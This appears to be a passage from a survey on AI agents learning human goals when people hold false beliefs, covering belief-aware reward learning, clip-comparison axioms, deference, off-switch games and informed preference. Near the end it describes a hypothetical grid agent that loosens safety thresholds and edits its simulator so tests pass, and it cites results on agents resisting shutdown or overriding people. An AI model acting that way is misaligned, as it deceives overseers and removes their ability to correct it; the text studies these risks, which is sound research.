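These limits show that a better model helps, but they are often too loose to indicate how much. With five actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and γ = 0.9, the limit on the divergence is 1,000Δ. But the divergence can't exceed about 21, because even the least likely action keeps some probability. The limit is therefore uninformative once Δ passes 0.02, and on the ledge Δ is 0.38. The constant c can also be very small. A person who strongly dislikes falling takes the long route almost every time. If she disliked it twice as much, her choices would hardly change, so they reveal little about how large F is.

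Hong and colleagues also simulated people with an "illusion of control", who think the environment is less random than it is. In three grids, the person could head for a distant goal, whose value the learner had to infer, or stop at a waypoint worth 1. The grids contained lava to avoid, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. The simulated person underestimated that share, so she headed for the goal even when the waypoint was much closer and safe to reach. As her belief became less accurate, the error in the inferred reward grew, but less than in proportion to the change in her policy. The same misjudgement caused the largest error in the grid where it changed her behaviour the most.

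This fits the route example, where a human who believes the chance of a fall is 0.05 instead of 0.01 still takes the ledge, and the agent correctly infers that F is below 600. Hong and colleagues' formula for the illusion raises each probability to a power n and rescales the results to sum to 1. With n = 2, a 0.20 chance of a fall becomes 0.04/(0.04 + 0.64), or about 0.059. That is just below the 0.06 at which the routes are equally good, so she takes the ledge and loses 14.

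In Hong and colleagues' last experiment, 10 people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft. The players didn't allow enough for gravity and often crashed before reaching pads off to one side. The team trained a program to imitate the players and treated it as the true human policy. As they mixed more of this policy into the learner's model, the learner's estimate of where the player wanted to land improved steadily. This was an easy test, because the reward had only one unknown number and each change moved the model directly towards the true policy, whereas researchers improving a real model of people don't know which changes would do that.

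### Learning her beliefs from tasks with known goals

Reddy and colleagues first estimate T_H, then the person's goals. They watch her do tasks whose rewards they already know, so any odd behaviour must come from her beliefs. In the route example, an agent that knows F is 100 and sees a threshold of 20 steps can work out that she believes the probability is 0.20.

Their method assumes that her beliefs stay fixed, that the agent knows the true dynamics, and that her actions are close to optimal under T_H. In a state s, she takes action a with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where

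Q(s, a) = E[ r + γV(s′) ] with s′ drawn from T_H, and V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

The sum runs over all actions. The algorithm searches for a T_H and, for each task, a function Q that satisfy these equations and make her observed actions as likely as possible. In principle it could also work with unknown rewards, but Reddy and colleagues found that this usually made T_H too hard to learn.

Even with known rewards, one task isn't enough to infer T_H, the person's beliefs about the dynamics. She might believe that every action leads straight to the goal, which would explain anything she did. Reddy and colleagues therefore fit a single T_H to several tasks with different goals. They can also restrict T_H to outcomes that some available action could really bring about, which assumes that she has only mixed up what the actions do.

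In a simulated grid, a standard method failed to learn the person's reward when it assumed their beliefs about the dynamics were correct. The same method learned the reward accurately when it used an estimate of T_H, the dynamics the person believed in. A method that estimated rewards and dynamics together did better than chance but much worse than the one that estimated T_H first.

Reddy and colleagues then tested the approach on 12 people playing Lunar Lander with nine landing sites. The players acted as if gravity were weaker than it was, and the algorithm's best explanation was that they expected a slower game. The researchers used this estimate to help the players. At each moment, the system worked out where a player expected her action to take the lander, then chose the action that would really take it there.

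With this help, players landed successfully significantly more often and crashed significantly less. Their rating of the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 out of 7. Their rating of "My actions were carried out" rose only from 4.83 to 5.50, which was not a significant change. We would expect this result if the problem was that what they pressed differed from what they meant.

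The improvement is indirect evidence that the algorithm found the players' real beliefs. The help also cut the lander's average speed by 30%, which might have prevented crashes whatever the players believed, and the study had no comparison group whose lander was only slowed down. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version to save effort. The help would work in either case, but telling players about gravity would correct the cause only if their beliefs were false. The study also didn't test reward learning on people, since the system only had to infer where they wanted the lander to go next.

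### Learning beliefs and goals together

An agent may have no tasks with known rewards to learn from. Gong and Zhang (2020) estimate T_H and the reward at the same time, using a person's ratings of the agent's behaviour. In their model, which Gong presents in detail, she compares the behaviour with what she would have done:

rating = highest rating × (π_H(a₁|s₁) × … × π_H(aₙ|sₙ))^(1/n)

Each factor is the probability that her preferred policy, π_H, gives to an action the agent took. Here π_H is random, with better actions more likely. The algorithm starts with separate priors over rewards and dynamics, then adjusts both to fit her ratings.

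Gong tested this on a simulated person in a 7-by-7 grid with one good corner and one bad corner. The simulated person either thought the up and down controls were swapped or had all four directions mixed up. The table shows how far each method's estimate was from the true reward.

| Method | Up and down swapped | All four mixed up |
|---|---|---|
| Gong and Zhang's joint estimate | 12.17 | 12.61 |
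| Older joint method, adapted to ratings | 16.43 | 17.62 |
| Gong and Zhang's method, assuming correct beliefs | 26.72 | 23.96 |
| Standard method, assuming correct beliefs | 23.32 | 28.02 |

The two methods that assumed the person's beliefs were correct learned nearly the opposite of the true reward. Someone who wants to reach the top corner but thinks up and down are swapped presses nearly the same buttons as someone who wants to reach the bottom corner and knows the controls.

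It also means that both explanations fit the data almost equally well, so the joint method probably succeeded partly because of its priors and a simple reward that depended only on the distances to two corners. In Gong and Zhang's model, a rating depends on the agent's actions, not their outcomes. We can therefore infer π_H from ratings, but not which combination of beliefs and reward produced it. On the ledges, we could again infer only qF.

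Gong also asked people to rate a robot that fetches coffee, sometimes in the rain. An umbrella keeps the robot dry but may make it spill the coffee. Participants saw either a humanoid robot or a wheeled one, with 12 valid responses for each. The study's designers had made the humanoid less likely to spill, but participants expected it to spill more (3.58 against 2.92 on a five-point scale, p = 0.047). They also cared more about keeping the humanoid dry (3.67 against 2.83, p = 0.027). The joint method ranked the two robots correctly on both measures, while the version that assumed correct beliefs reversed their order on staying dry. Random guessing would get both rankings right a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence that the method can infer people's beliefs.

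A later version in Gong's dissertation learns from comparisons between pairs of clips and starts by assuming that the person's beliefs resemble the true dynamics. On simulated people in navigation, Lunar Lander and two walking tasks, it did better than a leading method that ignores the person's beliefs. It performed nearly as well as an agent that knew the true reward.

### Three ways to judge a clip

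Marklund and Van Roy show that an agent can sometimes learn a person's goals without first finding out whether her beliefs are correct. This depends on how she judges short clips of behaviour, and they compare three possible scores:

- The partial return is the sum of the rewards in the clip, Σ r(s, a).
- The cumulative advantage is the sum of Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the best value she thinks is still attainable after the action and V(s) is the best attainable before it. It is the negative of Knox and colleagues' regret.
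- The bootstrapped return is the partial return plus V(s_T), the value she gives to the state in which the clip ends.

The table shows these scores for the human who believes the chance of a fall is 0.20. Each cell gives the score for the ledge, then the score for the long route.

| Score | Clip of the first step | Clip of a whole trip without a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1, −1 | −4, −10 |
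| Cumulative advantage | −14, 0 | −14, 0 |
| Bootstrapped return | −24, −10 | −4, −10 |

A person who judges by partial return has no preference about which way the agent sets off, because each first step has a penalty of 1. A person who judges by cumulative advantage or bootstrapped return prefers the first step of the long route. These two scores lead to different preferences when the clips show whole trips and the agent crosses the ledge safely. Someone using cumulative advantage still prefers the long route, because crossing the ledge was a bad decision with a lucky outcome, while someone using bootstrapped return prefers the ledge, because the trip is over and its total penalty was only 4. Researchers could use clips like these to find out which score describes people better.

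In Marklund and Van Roy's grid with the treasure, the stretch that takes the robot to the left edge has a partial return of −1, and the other stretch has −2. If people judged stretches by partial return, everyone would prefer the one to the left edge, even those who think it is a dead end. Marklund and Van Roy find this implausible, and they point to work by Christiano and colleagues in 2017. Reward functions learned there under the partial-return assumption gave credit for rewards still to come, as if people had been thinking ahead.

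Suppose the person wrongly thinks that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, and the agent knows that it doesn't. If the agent assumes she judges by cumulative advantage under the true dynamics, it can explain her choices only by a large reward at the left edge. If it fits a bootstrapped return instead, it can assign the left edge a high value V without changing the reward. It then discards V and plans with the reward and its own knowledge of the grid.

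### Why wrong advantages lead back to the preferred policy

If a person with mistaken beliefs about the dynamics judges by cumulative advantage, the agent ends up following π_H, the policy she believes is optimal. With enough comparisons, the agent learns the advantage she assigns to every action. In each state, this advantage is 0 for the action she thinks best and negative or 0 for all others.

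If the agent treats these advantages as rewards, following π_H earns 0 at every step. No policy can earn more under any dynamics, because no reward is above 0. So π_H is optimal for the learned reward even when the agent plans with the true T. At the start of the route example, the ledge gets a reward of −14 and the long route gets 0, so the agent takes the long route and loses 5.

The agent might instead look for a reward function that would produce the same advantages under the true dynamics. The optimal actions for that reward are the ones with an advantage of 0, which are again the actions of π_H. The agent's knowledge of the ledge therefore never affects what it does there, and in the grid it keeps trying to move left through the wall.

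### The two axioms and the Alignment Theorem

Marklund and Van Roy derive the bootstrapped return from two axioms. The reward axiom states that, for some reward function r, the person prefers whichever lottery over infinite futures has the higher expected total reward. They compare infinite totals by taking the limit of the difference between discounted sums as the discount factor γ approaches 1.

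The alignment axiom connects these preferences to her choices between clips. By this axiom, she imagines every clip continuing under the same policy and dynamics, and she prefers clip h to clip h′ exactly when she prefers the futures that begin with h to those that begin with h′. Her imagined continuation can be completely wrong, but the long-run share of time it spends in each state must not depend on where it starts.

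If both axioms hold, then by the Alignment Theorem some pair (r, V) expresses her choices between clips by bootstrapped return, and in any such pair r expresses her preferences between lotteries. An agent that finds a pair fitting her choices has therefore found her goals, even if V reflects false beliefs.

A pair exists because each future can be split into the clip and the continuation she imagines after it. Let r̄ be the average reward per step of that continuation. Measured relative to r̄, the total reward of a future is the sum of r − r̄ over the clip, plus a value V that depends only on the clip's last state. Her beliefs affect r − r̄ only through r̄, which is the same at every step.

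To show that r is unique, the proof compares clips that end in the same state, so that V cancels. It scores the best possible step 1 and the worst 0. It then compares a clip that repeats any other step many times with an equally long clip that mixes best and worst steps. The proportion of best steps at which her preference switches from one clip to the other gives the repeated step's reward. This fixes r up to a change of scale and an added constant, neither of which alters her ranking of infinite futures.

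The constant does matter in a task that ends. Adding 2 to the reward for every step turns the −1 per step in the route example into +1, and an agent would then choose the longest route. To avoid this, the agent must also add 2 per step in the state after the trip.

### Where the axioms fail

The alignment axiom excludes a person who thinks a mistake can be permanent. Suppose she believes that a fallen agent loses 1 per step forever, while one that reaches the goal loses nothing more. She would accept a detour of any length to avoid a fall. V would have to be lower for the fallen state than for the goal by more than any number of steps, which is impossible if V is finite. The original example avoids this problem because a fall has a single penalty of 100, and both falling and reaching the goal end the trip. The theorem therefore doesn't cover beliefs about irreversible harm, where a wrong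 inference might do the most damage.

The axiom also requires her to imagine the same continuation after every clip, so she can't learn from what she watches. The human who thought the ledge was equally likely to be sound or crumbling changed her mind after four safe crossings. If a clip showed her those crossings, her V would change. Marklund and Van Roy mention this kind of learning as a possible extension.

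The axiom seems to exclude people who judge by partial return and ignore the future. For them V is 0 everywhere, and usually no continuation they could imagine would give those values. Marklund and Van Roy solve this by adding a fictitious state with no reward that everything moves to when the clip ends. Someone who ignores the future then counts as someone who imagines nothing more will happen.

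Finally, the proof uses clips of events that could not occur. It repeats a step many times in a row even if that step moves the agent somewhere else, so the person might have to compare clips of an agent reaching the end of the ledge fifty times without walking back. Such clips may not be necessary, since Marklund and Van Roy's simulations used only possible moves and still recovered the reward.

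### Which assumption recovers the goal

Marklund and Van Roy also work out what happens when the learner is wrong about how the person judges clips. The table shows whether a learner with unlimited data and knowledge of the true dynamics ends up with a reward that matches the person's goals.

| How she judges clips | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes cumulative advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
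|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | yes | no | yes |
| Cumulative advantage, correct beliefs | yes | yes | yes |
| Cumulative advantage, wrong beliefs | no | no | no |
| Bootstrapped return | no | no | yes |

The safest choice is to assume bootstrapped return, because that assumption works whenever any of the three does. Partial return is the special case of bootstrapped return in which V is 0.

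A learner that assumes a person judges clips by partial return can infer the wrong rewards if she judges by bootstrapped return. For example, one action earns 0 and leads to a state she values at 1, while another earns 0.5 and leads to a state she values at −1. She prefers the clip of the first action because its bootstrapped return is 1, compared with −0.5 for the second. A learner that sees this pair often enough wrongly concludes that the first action has the higher reward, and it makes this error even if her state values are correct.

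None of the three assumptions works for a person who has wrong beliefs and judges by cumulative advantage. There is some evidence that people judge in roughly this way. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* cites a 2015 study by Ho and colleagues, which found that people's feedback often reflects how good an action is compared with the best one available. If people also compare clips this way, assuming bootstrapped return won't prevent their false beliefs from misleading an agent.

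### How many comparisons it takes

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5-by-5 grid and stay there. One knew that walls stop the robot, and the other thought the robot would come out on the opposite side. Each compared pairs of random three-step clips and chose more reliably when the difference in bootstrapped return was larger. The learner recovered the same reward from both people.

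The learner needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the root-mean-square error to 0.1, on a scale where the lowest reward is 0 and the highest is 1. It had to estimate a reward and a value for each of the 25 cells, so this is about 300 comparisons per estimate. An error of 0.5 in one cell and none in the other 24 would also give 0.1, so this measure can hide a large mistake in one place.

Learning slowed significantly when the researchers multiplied the person's values by 2, 4 or 8, because the larger differences in V made the differences in reward hard to detect. The ledge has this problem because the human believes that the two possible first steps lead to states worth −23 and −9, while each step itself has a reward of only −1.

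Comparing clips that end in the same state avoids this. The difference between their scores is

[Σ r(h) + V(s_T)] − [Σ r(h′) + V(s_T)] = Σ r(h) − Σ r(h′)

When a person compares two trips that have both ended, her beliefs about what comes next don't affect her choice, because nothing more can happen in either trip. Suppose the agent shows her one trip that ends in a fall and another that wanders for a long time before reaching the goal. Her choice depends only on whether she would rather have the fall or the extra steps. By varying the length of the wandering, the agent can find that a fall is as bad as 100 steps, whatever she believes about the ledge. In the simulations, such pairs sped up learning, and they helped most when the values were large.

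The clips have to show what actually happened. In the trial with Elfie, participants judged plans she never carried out, so they had to imagine whether she would slip. An agent would also have to show a fall, real or simulated, to learn how much a fall matters. Even then, mistaken beliefs stop affecting people's judgments only if they judge by bootstrapped return. A person who judges by cumulative advantage still marks the safe crossing down by 14, because she thinks it was a bad decision.

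### Means mistaken for ends

A learner that makes the wrong assumption about how people judge clips can do great harm even when those people's beliefs are correct. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy study an agent that moves between three states. It earns 0 in the common state, −1 in an instrumental state and a large reward M in the final state. An attempt to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability ε. From the instrumental state, the agent can stay or move to the final state, which leads back to the common state.

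With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always tries to move on takes about 102 steps to complete a round and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best it can do. Suppose the learned reward gives 1 instead of −1 for the instrumental state, because people are glad to see the agent there. Under that reward, staying put earns 1 per step and completing rounds earns only about 0.21, so the agent stays. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible result.

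The paper's main theorem covers any learned reward that mixes the true reward with the value of each state. The agent gets stuck in this way however small the share of value is, if M is large enough and ε small enough. A standard learner can produce a much worse mixture. If people judge by bootstrapped return and the learner assumes partial return, it will learn the value function itself, apart from a constant, from comparisons of single steps that start in the same state. The starting state contributes the same to both clips, so the clips differ only in how much the person values the states they lead to, and the learner treats that value as reward.

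Cumulative advantage also depends on expected future reward, but treating it as a reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged when beliefs are correct. Advantage measures how much of the best attainable value an action loses, so the agent gains nothing by waiting in a promising state. A reward equal to the state's value would give the agent more reward for every step it spends there.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy expect trouble where the agent can't often revisit the states with high reward but can stay in states that lead to them. They find an example in a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The theorem applies only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues doubt that real learned rewards are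 exact mixtures of reward and value.

Treating a person's values as rewards does more harm when the person has a false belief about the dynamics, because the agent may settle in a state that does not lead to the goal. For example, a person who thinks the grid wraps around gives the left edge a high value, and a learner that treats this value as a reward can leave the robot waiting beside a wall.

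## Whether an agent should act on knowledge the human lacks

Suppose an agent knows that the ledge is safe and the human believes it isn't. The agent can take the long route she prefers or the short one that would serve her better. The argument for the short route, and for following π* in general, has four premises:

1. She cares about outcomes, not about how the agent reaches them or who decides.
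2. The agent knows the dynamics better than she does.
3. The agent has her goals right.
4. If she knew the dynamics, she would rank π* first.

If all four are true, following π_H deprives her of something she wants and gives her nothing in return. When the chance of a fall is 0.01 and she believes it is 0.20, she loses 5.

### What delegation is worth

A person who is unsure about the ledge can work out whether to let the agent choose. Suppose she thinks p is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.20. If she chose herself, she would take the long route, which gives −10, because the short one averages −14.5. An informed agent that shares her goals would get −5 or −10 with equal probability, which averages −7.5, as in the earlier example of delegation. She therefore expects to gain 2.5 by letting the agent choose.

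She may doubt that the agent shares her goals. If an agent with the wrong goals would bring her −50, and q is the probability that its goals are right, then delegating is worth

−7.5q − 50(1 − q)

This exceeds −10 only if q is above 40/42.5, or about 94%, because she stands to gain only 2.5 but could lose 40.

| What an agent with the wrong goals would bring | How sure she must be of its goals |
|---|---|
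| −17 | 74% |
| −50 | 94% |
| −1,000 | 99.7% |

The first row describes an agent that can choose only between the two routes. At worst, it always picks the wrong one, which gives −10 when p is 0.01 and −24 when p is 0.20, an average of −17. The agent's knowledge of the ledge can never gain her more than 2.5, but how much she could lose depends on what else the agent can do, so she can delegate with much less trust if it is restricted to the two routes.

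### The value of information

The gain of 2.5 illustrates a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Under this theorem, someone who maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points out that Frank Ramsey had the result in an unpublished note and that Hosiasson anticipated the argument in 1931.

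The proof compares two orders of events. Let V(a|k) be the expected value of action a once she has learned k. Then

E[ max V(a|k) ] ≥ max E[ V(a|k) ]

where each maximum is over actions and each average is over what she might learn. On the left she learns first and then picks the best action. On the right she picks one action in advance. The left side can't be smaller, because she could always ignore what she learned and take the action she would have picked anyway. On the ledge, the two sides are −7.5 and −10.

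Delegation gives her the same benefit without her learning anything, provided the agent acts as she would have acted on the information. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) build a theory of deference on this idea in *Deference Done Better*. In their sense, you defer to an expert if, for any decision, you would prefer to use the expert's opinions instead of your own, as if you were granting power of attorney. They prove that you defer in this sense exactly when you expect the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

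An expert doesn't have to be perfect to be trusted with a decision. *Local Trust* describes an adviser, Alice, who is somewhat overconfident when she is 75% sure of something, but you would still do at least as well by letting her decide, whatever the payoffs. An agent that is right about the ledge 80% of the time and always acts on its first impression is worth −9.4 to the human, slightly better than choosing for herself. At 70% it is worth −10.35, so she should keep the decision. That loss comes from the agent's overconfidence rather than its ignorance, because an agent that knew it was right only 70% of the time would take the long route whatever its first impression, and she would lose nothing by delegating.

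*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the theorem's unrestricted conclusion false and examines what the proof assumes. One assumption is that learning does not itself affect how well each action turns out. But a walker who learns how deep a drop is may lose her nerve and become more likely to slip. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem also fails for people whose beliefs are too imprecise to express as single probabilities, under the existing rules for choosing with such beliefs.

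The calculation's most important limit for deciding whether to override people is that it uses the human's own probabilities. Someone who is certain that p is 0.20 expects to learn only that p is 0.20, so she assigns the information no value. The people who would gain most from an agent's knowledge may therefore see the least reason to delegate. An agent that acts on its knowledge anyway has to justify doing so by what the human would want if she knew more, rather than by what she wants now.

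### Caring who decides

Many people want to run their own lives and would object to an agent that overruled them, even if the result was better for them. One reply is to count being overruled as part of the outcome. If being overruled lowers her reward by 3, the ledge is worth −8 and is still better than the long route. If it lowers her reward by 6, the ledge is worth −11, and obeying her is the optimal policy under her full reward.

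The penalty has to apply whenever the agent overrules the human, whether or not she finds out. Otherwise, the agent could avoid it by hiding what it did. The agent must also know how large the penalty is, and it can get this wrong, as it can other things about her goals.

This reply assumes that she would give up some control for good enough results, but she may not. A patient who refuses an operation usually means that the surgeon may not operate, whatever the benefits. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) distinguishes consequentialist objectives, which depend only on outcomes, from deontological ones, which depend directly on actions. The argument for π* is consequentialist. If the human's wish to decide limits what the agent may do, the agent's better knowledge is a reason to tell her about the ledge, but it doesn't permit the agent to take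 the ledge against her will.

### When each side knows something

An agent may know more than a person about one thing and less about another. *what do experts know* illustrates this with lockdowns. Epidemiologists know how a disease spreads, but a lockdown also affects the economy and can harm the mental health of people who live alone. Even someone who could predict all the effects might have no special expertise in weighing them against each other. Dorst and colleagues allow for deferring to someone on only some questions. For example, you might trust a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain but not about whether to throw out your bananas.

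The natural reply is for the human and the agent to combine what they know. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this can matter, using an example in which a human wants an assistant to run code that deletes files. Only the human knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether the code is the older or the newer kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

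| Operating system | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission, the human should approve only on version 2.0, and the expected payoff is 1. Without any other communication, the best policy is for the assistant to run older code at once and ask only about newer code. The human can then infer from the question that the code is newer, so she can approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0. The expected payoff rises to 1.75. If the assistant never asked, it would be only 0.5. If the two could share everything they know, they would run the code only when it worked, for a payoff of 2.

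Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, it can make the decision alone without loss. When each side knows something relevant that the other doesn't, giving the human more information can, counterintuitively, lead an optimal assistant to defer to her less.

The human in their model lacks some facts but reasons correctly from the ones she has. A person with a false T_H may also draw the wrong conclusion from what the agent does. If she is certain that p is 0.20, she will take the agent's request to use the ledge as a sign that the agent is faulty.

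### A veto based on a mistake

An agent that knows more than the human must also decide whether to let the human stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues give a robot three options: act at once, which is worth U to the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce its plan and wait, which lets her switch it off. The robot wants what is best for her but doesn't know U.

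If the human lets the plan go ahead exactly when U is positive, the expected value of waiting is the average of max(U, 0). This is at least as good as acting or switching off, and strictly better if U could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the benefit of waiting to the value of information, because the human's decision reveals whether U is positive.

The guarantee depends on her judging U correctly. In the ledge example, suppose the robot takes the long route if she says no. The robot knows that p is 0.01 but is unsure how much she minds a fall. It thinks there is a 90% chance that her penalty for a fall is 100, which makes the ledge better by 5, and a 10% chance that it is 1,000, which makes the ledge worse by 4.

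| What the robot does | Expected gain over the long route |
|---|---|
| Takes the ledge without asking | 4.1 |
| Asks a human who knows that p is 0.01 | 4.5 |
| Asks a human who believes that p is 0.20 | 0 |

The mistaken human says no whichever penalty she has, so her answer tells the robot nothing about her goals. A formula in *The Off-Switch Game* makes the same point more generally. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

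σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(she overrules its best guess)

Here π(U) is the probability that she allows the plan, and π′(U) is how quickly that probability rises with U. If she refuses regardless of U, π′(U) is 0, so the robot never gains by waiting.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that some people shouldn't have an off switch, such as a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. But they model human error as random noise, which causes mistakes mainly when little is at stake. A false belief can have the opposite effect, because the more dangerous she wrongly thinks the ledge is, the more likely she is to refuse. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to arbitrary beliefs and kinds of irrationality, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

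Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that an agent might not defer because it does not value learning, or because it is not certain that it will learn our actual preferences. A refusal based on a wrong estimate of p illustrates the second reason. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds that a robot has less incentive to defer if it is too certain of what a person wants and knows that she is irrational. Designing such agents is also difficult for reasons other than uncertainty about her goals. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves theorems suggesting that agents meeting some conditions that seem innocuous will often try to prevent a shutdown button from being pressed or cause it to be pressed.

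An agent that concludes that a person is mistaken may itself be mistaken. If it ignores her refusal, she gains 5 if the agent is right about p and loses 14 if she is right. So even an agent that knows her goals perfectly should ignore her refusal only if it is more than 74% sure that its own estimate is correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make a similar point in a footnote, saying that a robot with complete knowledge of a person's utility function still needs an off switch, because the person may know a key fact about the world that the robot doesn't.

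### Orders that make no sense to the agent

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives a long series of orders. The robot estimates the person's reward from all the orders so far, then does whatever is best under that estimate, even if it must disobey the latest order. They define the autonomy advantage as the extra reward the robot can expect over following orders. They prove that the best possible robot of this kind never has a negative advantage, and that it always obeys only if the person always gives the best order.

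The advantage is possible because the simulated person's mistakes are random, so the robot can average over many orders to find out what she values. In the main model, what happens in one round has no effect on the next, so she can't have false beliefs about where actions lead. But if she wrongly believes p is 0.20, averaging over more orders won't correct the error, and a robot that assumes she knows p will attribute her orders to a dread of falling and obey them all.

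The proof also assumes that the robot's model of the human is right. In simulations, when the model left out features she cared about, the robot disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than a fully obedient one. Extra, irrelevant features made the robot more obedient and did no lasting harm.

An agent that tries to correct a person's mistakes may not be able to tell from her orders whether she is mistaken or values something its model leaves out. Suppose she orders a robot to take a 12-step route when a 10-step route is just as safe. If the robot's model includes only steps and falls, no penalty for falling can explain her order, so it takes the shorter route. This saves her two steps if she gave the order because she falsely believed the shorter route was dangerous. But if she wanted the robot to go by the river, its incomplete model has led it to take away something she valued.

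Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot obey for the first few rounds (ten in their simulation) and check how often the human's orders fit its model. If too many don't, it goes on obeying. In their simulations, this recovered much of what a robot whose model was missing features would otherwise have lost. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should err on the side of obedience. The test can't distinguish a gap in the robot's model from a false belief held by the human, so a robot that uses it will also go on obeying some orders based on mistakes.

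### A better policy or an error in the objective

A capable agent is useful partly because it finds policies that nobody foresaw. Marklund and colleagues give the example of rewarding an agent for curing cancer without knowing how it should do so. The same freedom lets the agent exploit any flaw in the objective. They imagine an agent that runs the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and for writing code that passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout, and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass.

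An operator who notices the looser thresholds may be unable to tell why they changed. The agent may have discovered that the old thresholds were far too cautious, like the human's estimate of 0.20, or it may be sacrificing safety to reduce the count of outages. She can't judge which without knowing what the grid would do under the new settings, and she doesn't know that.

An agent that surprises the human gives her some evidence that its goals are wrong. Suppose she is 94% sure that its goals are right and thinks there is a 50% chance that the ledge is safe. An agent with the right goals would surprise her only if the ledge is safe, while an agent with the wrong goals would always surprise her. If the agent sets off in an unexpected direction, her confidence in its goals should therefore fall to about 89%. She shouldn't lose all confidence, since a knowledgeable agent that never surprised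 her would be of little use.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a theorem about how much a designer has to tell a very capable agent to keep it safe. The agent knows the environment perfectly and maximises a fixed written reward. If the result is to have at least an acceptable value V, the written reward must contain at least this many bits of information about the true one:

(1/a) × KL(V, v)

Here a is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, and v is roughly what the agent would achieve by maximising an objective unrelated to the human's. KL(V, v) is the KL divergence between flips of two coins that land heads with probabilities V and v.

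The size of this limit depends heavily on v. If V is 0.5, v is 0.001 and a is one in a million, the limit is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which a designer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is prohibitive because specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes, which would make v extremely small. Their theorem also assumes that learning whether one outcome is good gives no information about any other. They acknowledge this and prove a second version in which groups of similar outcomes share a reward, but the groups are still independent of one another. People's values are more regular than that, so the theorem shows that a capable agent with a fixed objective can be disastrous under certain conditions, but not how likely this is.

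They propose that the designer either limit the agent's capabilities, for example by keeping its policy close to a harmless one, or keep updating the objective as the agent works. Limiting the agent loses some of the benefit of its knowledge, since an agent that may only choose between the two known routes will never find a tunnel. But they prove that, under mild conditions, a limited agent can still be useful.

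### What she would want if she knew

The argument for π* also relies on informed preference, an idea that philosophers have long used to define what is good for a person. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton describes a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie has the right goal, feeling better, but he doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed version of Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so on Railton's account drinking them is good for him.

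The economist John Harsanyi made a similar distinction in 1977 between a person's manifest preferences and her true preferences, which are the ones she would have if she had all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. He thought social policy should satisfy people's true preferences.

Railton asks what the informed person would want for her uninformed self, which can differ from what she would choose for her informed self. An informed human would happily walk the ledge. But if her uninformed self has to go along and will be terrified, with a penalty of 6, the ledge is worth −11 to her, and the informed version would send her the long way round. So the agent can't simply give a human who doesn't know p the policy that would be best if she did.

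David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubts that a single informed viewpoint is possible. To compare the lives open to her, a person would have to know what each is like from the inside, but some experiences interfere with others. For example, someone who has sampled a hundred ways of life cannot know what it is like to have known only one. Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), argues that full information would change a person profoundly. The informed version might have a different character and concerns, and it is unclear why her preferences should have any authority over the person who exists now.

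These objections are much weaker when the missing information is small. Learning that p is 0.01 doesn't change who someone is, and Lonnie needs only one fact about dehydration. The objections become serious when an agent claims to know which career, city or marriage would suit the human, because the facts she lacks include what it would be like to become the person who had chosen it. Learning those facts may change her reward as well as her forecasts, and then π*, which is defined for a fixed reward, no longer determines what she would prefer.

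### Values tied to a mistaken picture of the world

So far the agent and the human have agreed about which states exist and disagreed only about how likely each one is. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth considers what happens when they also disagree about which states exist. People care about trees, cars and other people's happiness. These are latent variables, which a person infers from what she sees and hears and which exist primarily as parts of her model of the world. But she cares about how they really are, not how they seem to her. Wentworth gives the example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy. An agent can't satisfy her wish just by making her believe that they are happy, but if there are no ghosts, it is unclear what would satisfy it.

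The agent's predictions may therefore be wrong if it plans with the human's model, but if it plans with a better model, the things she values may not appear in it. In that case, more accurate probabilities don't help, because the reward function is missing one of its inputs.

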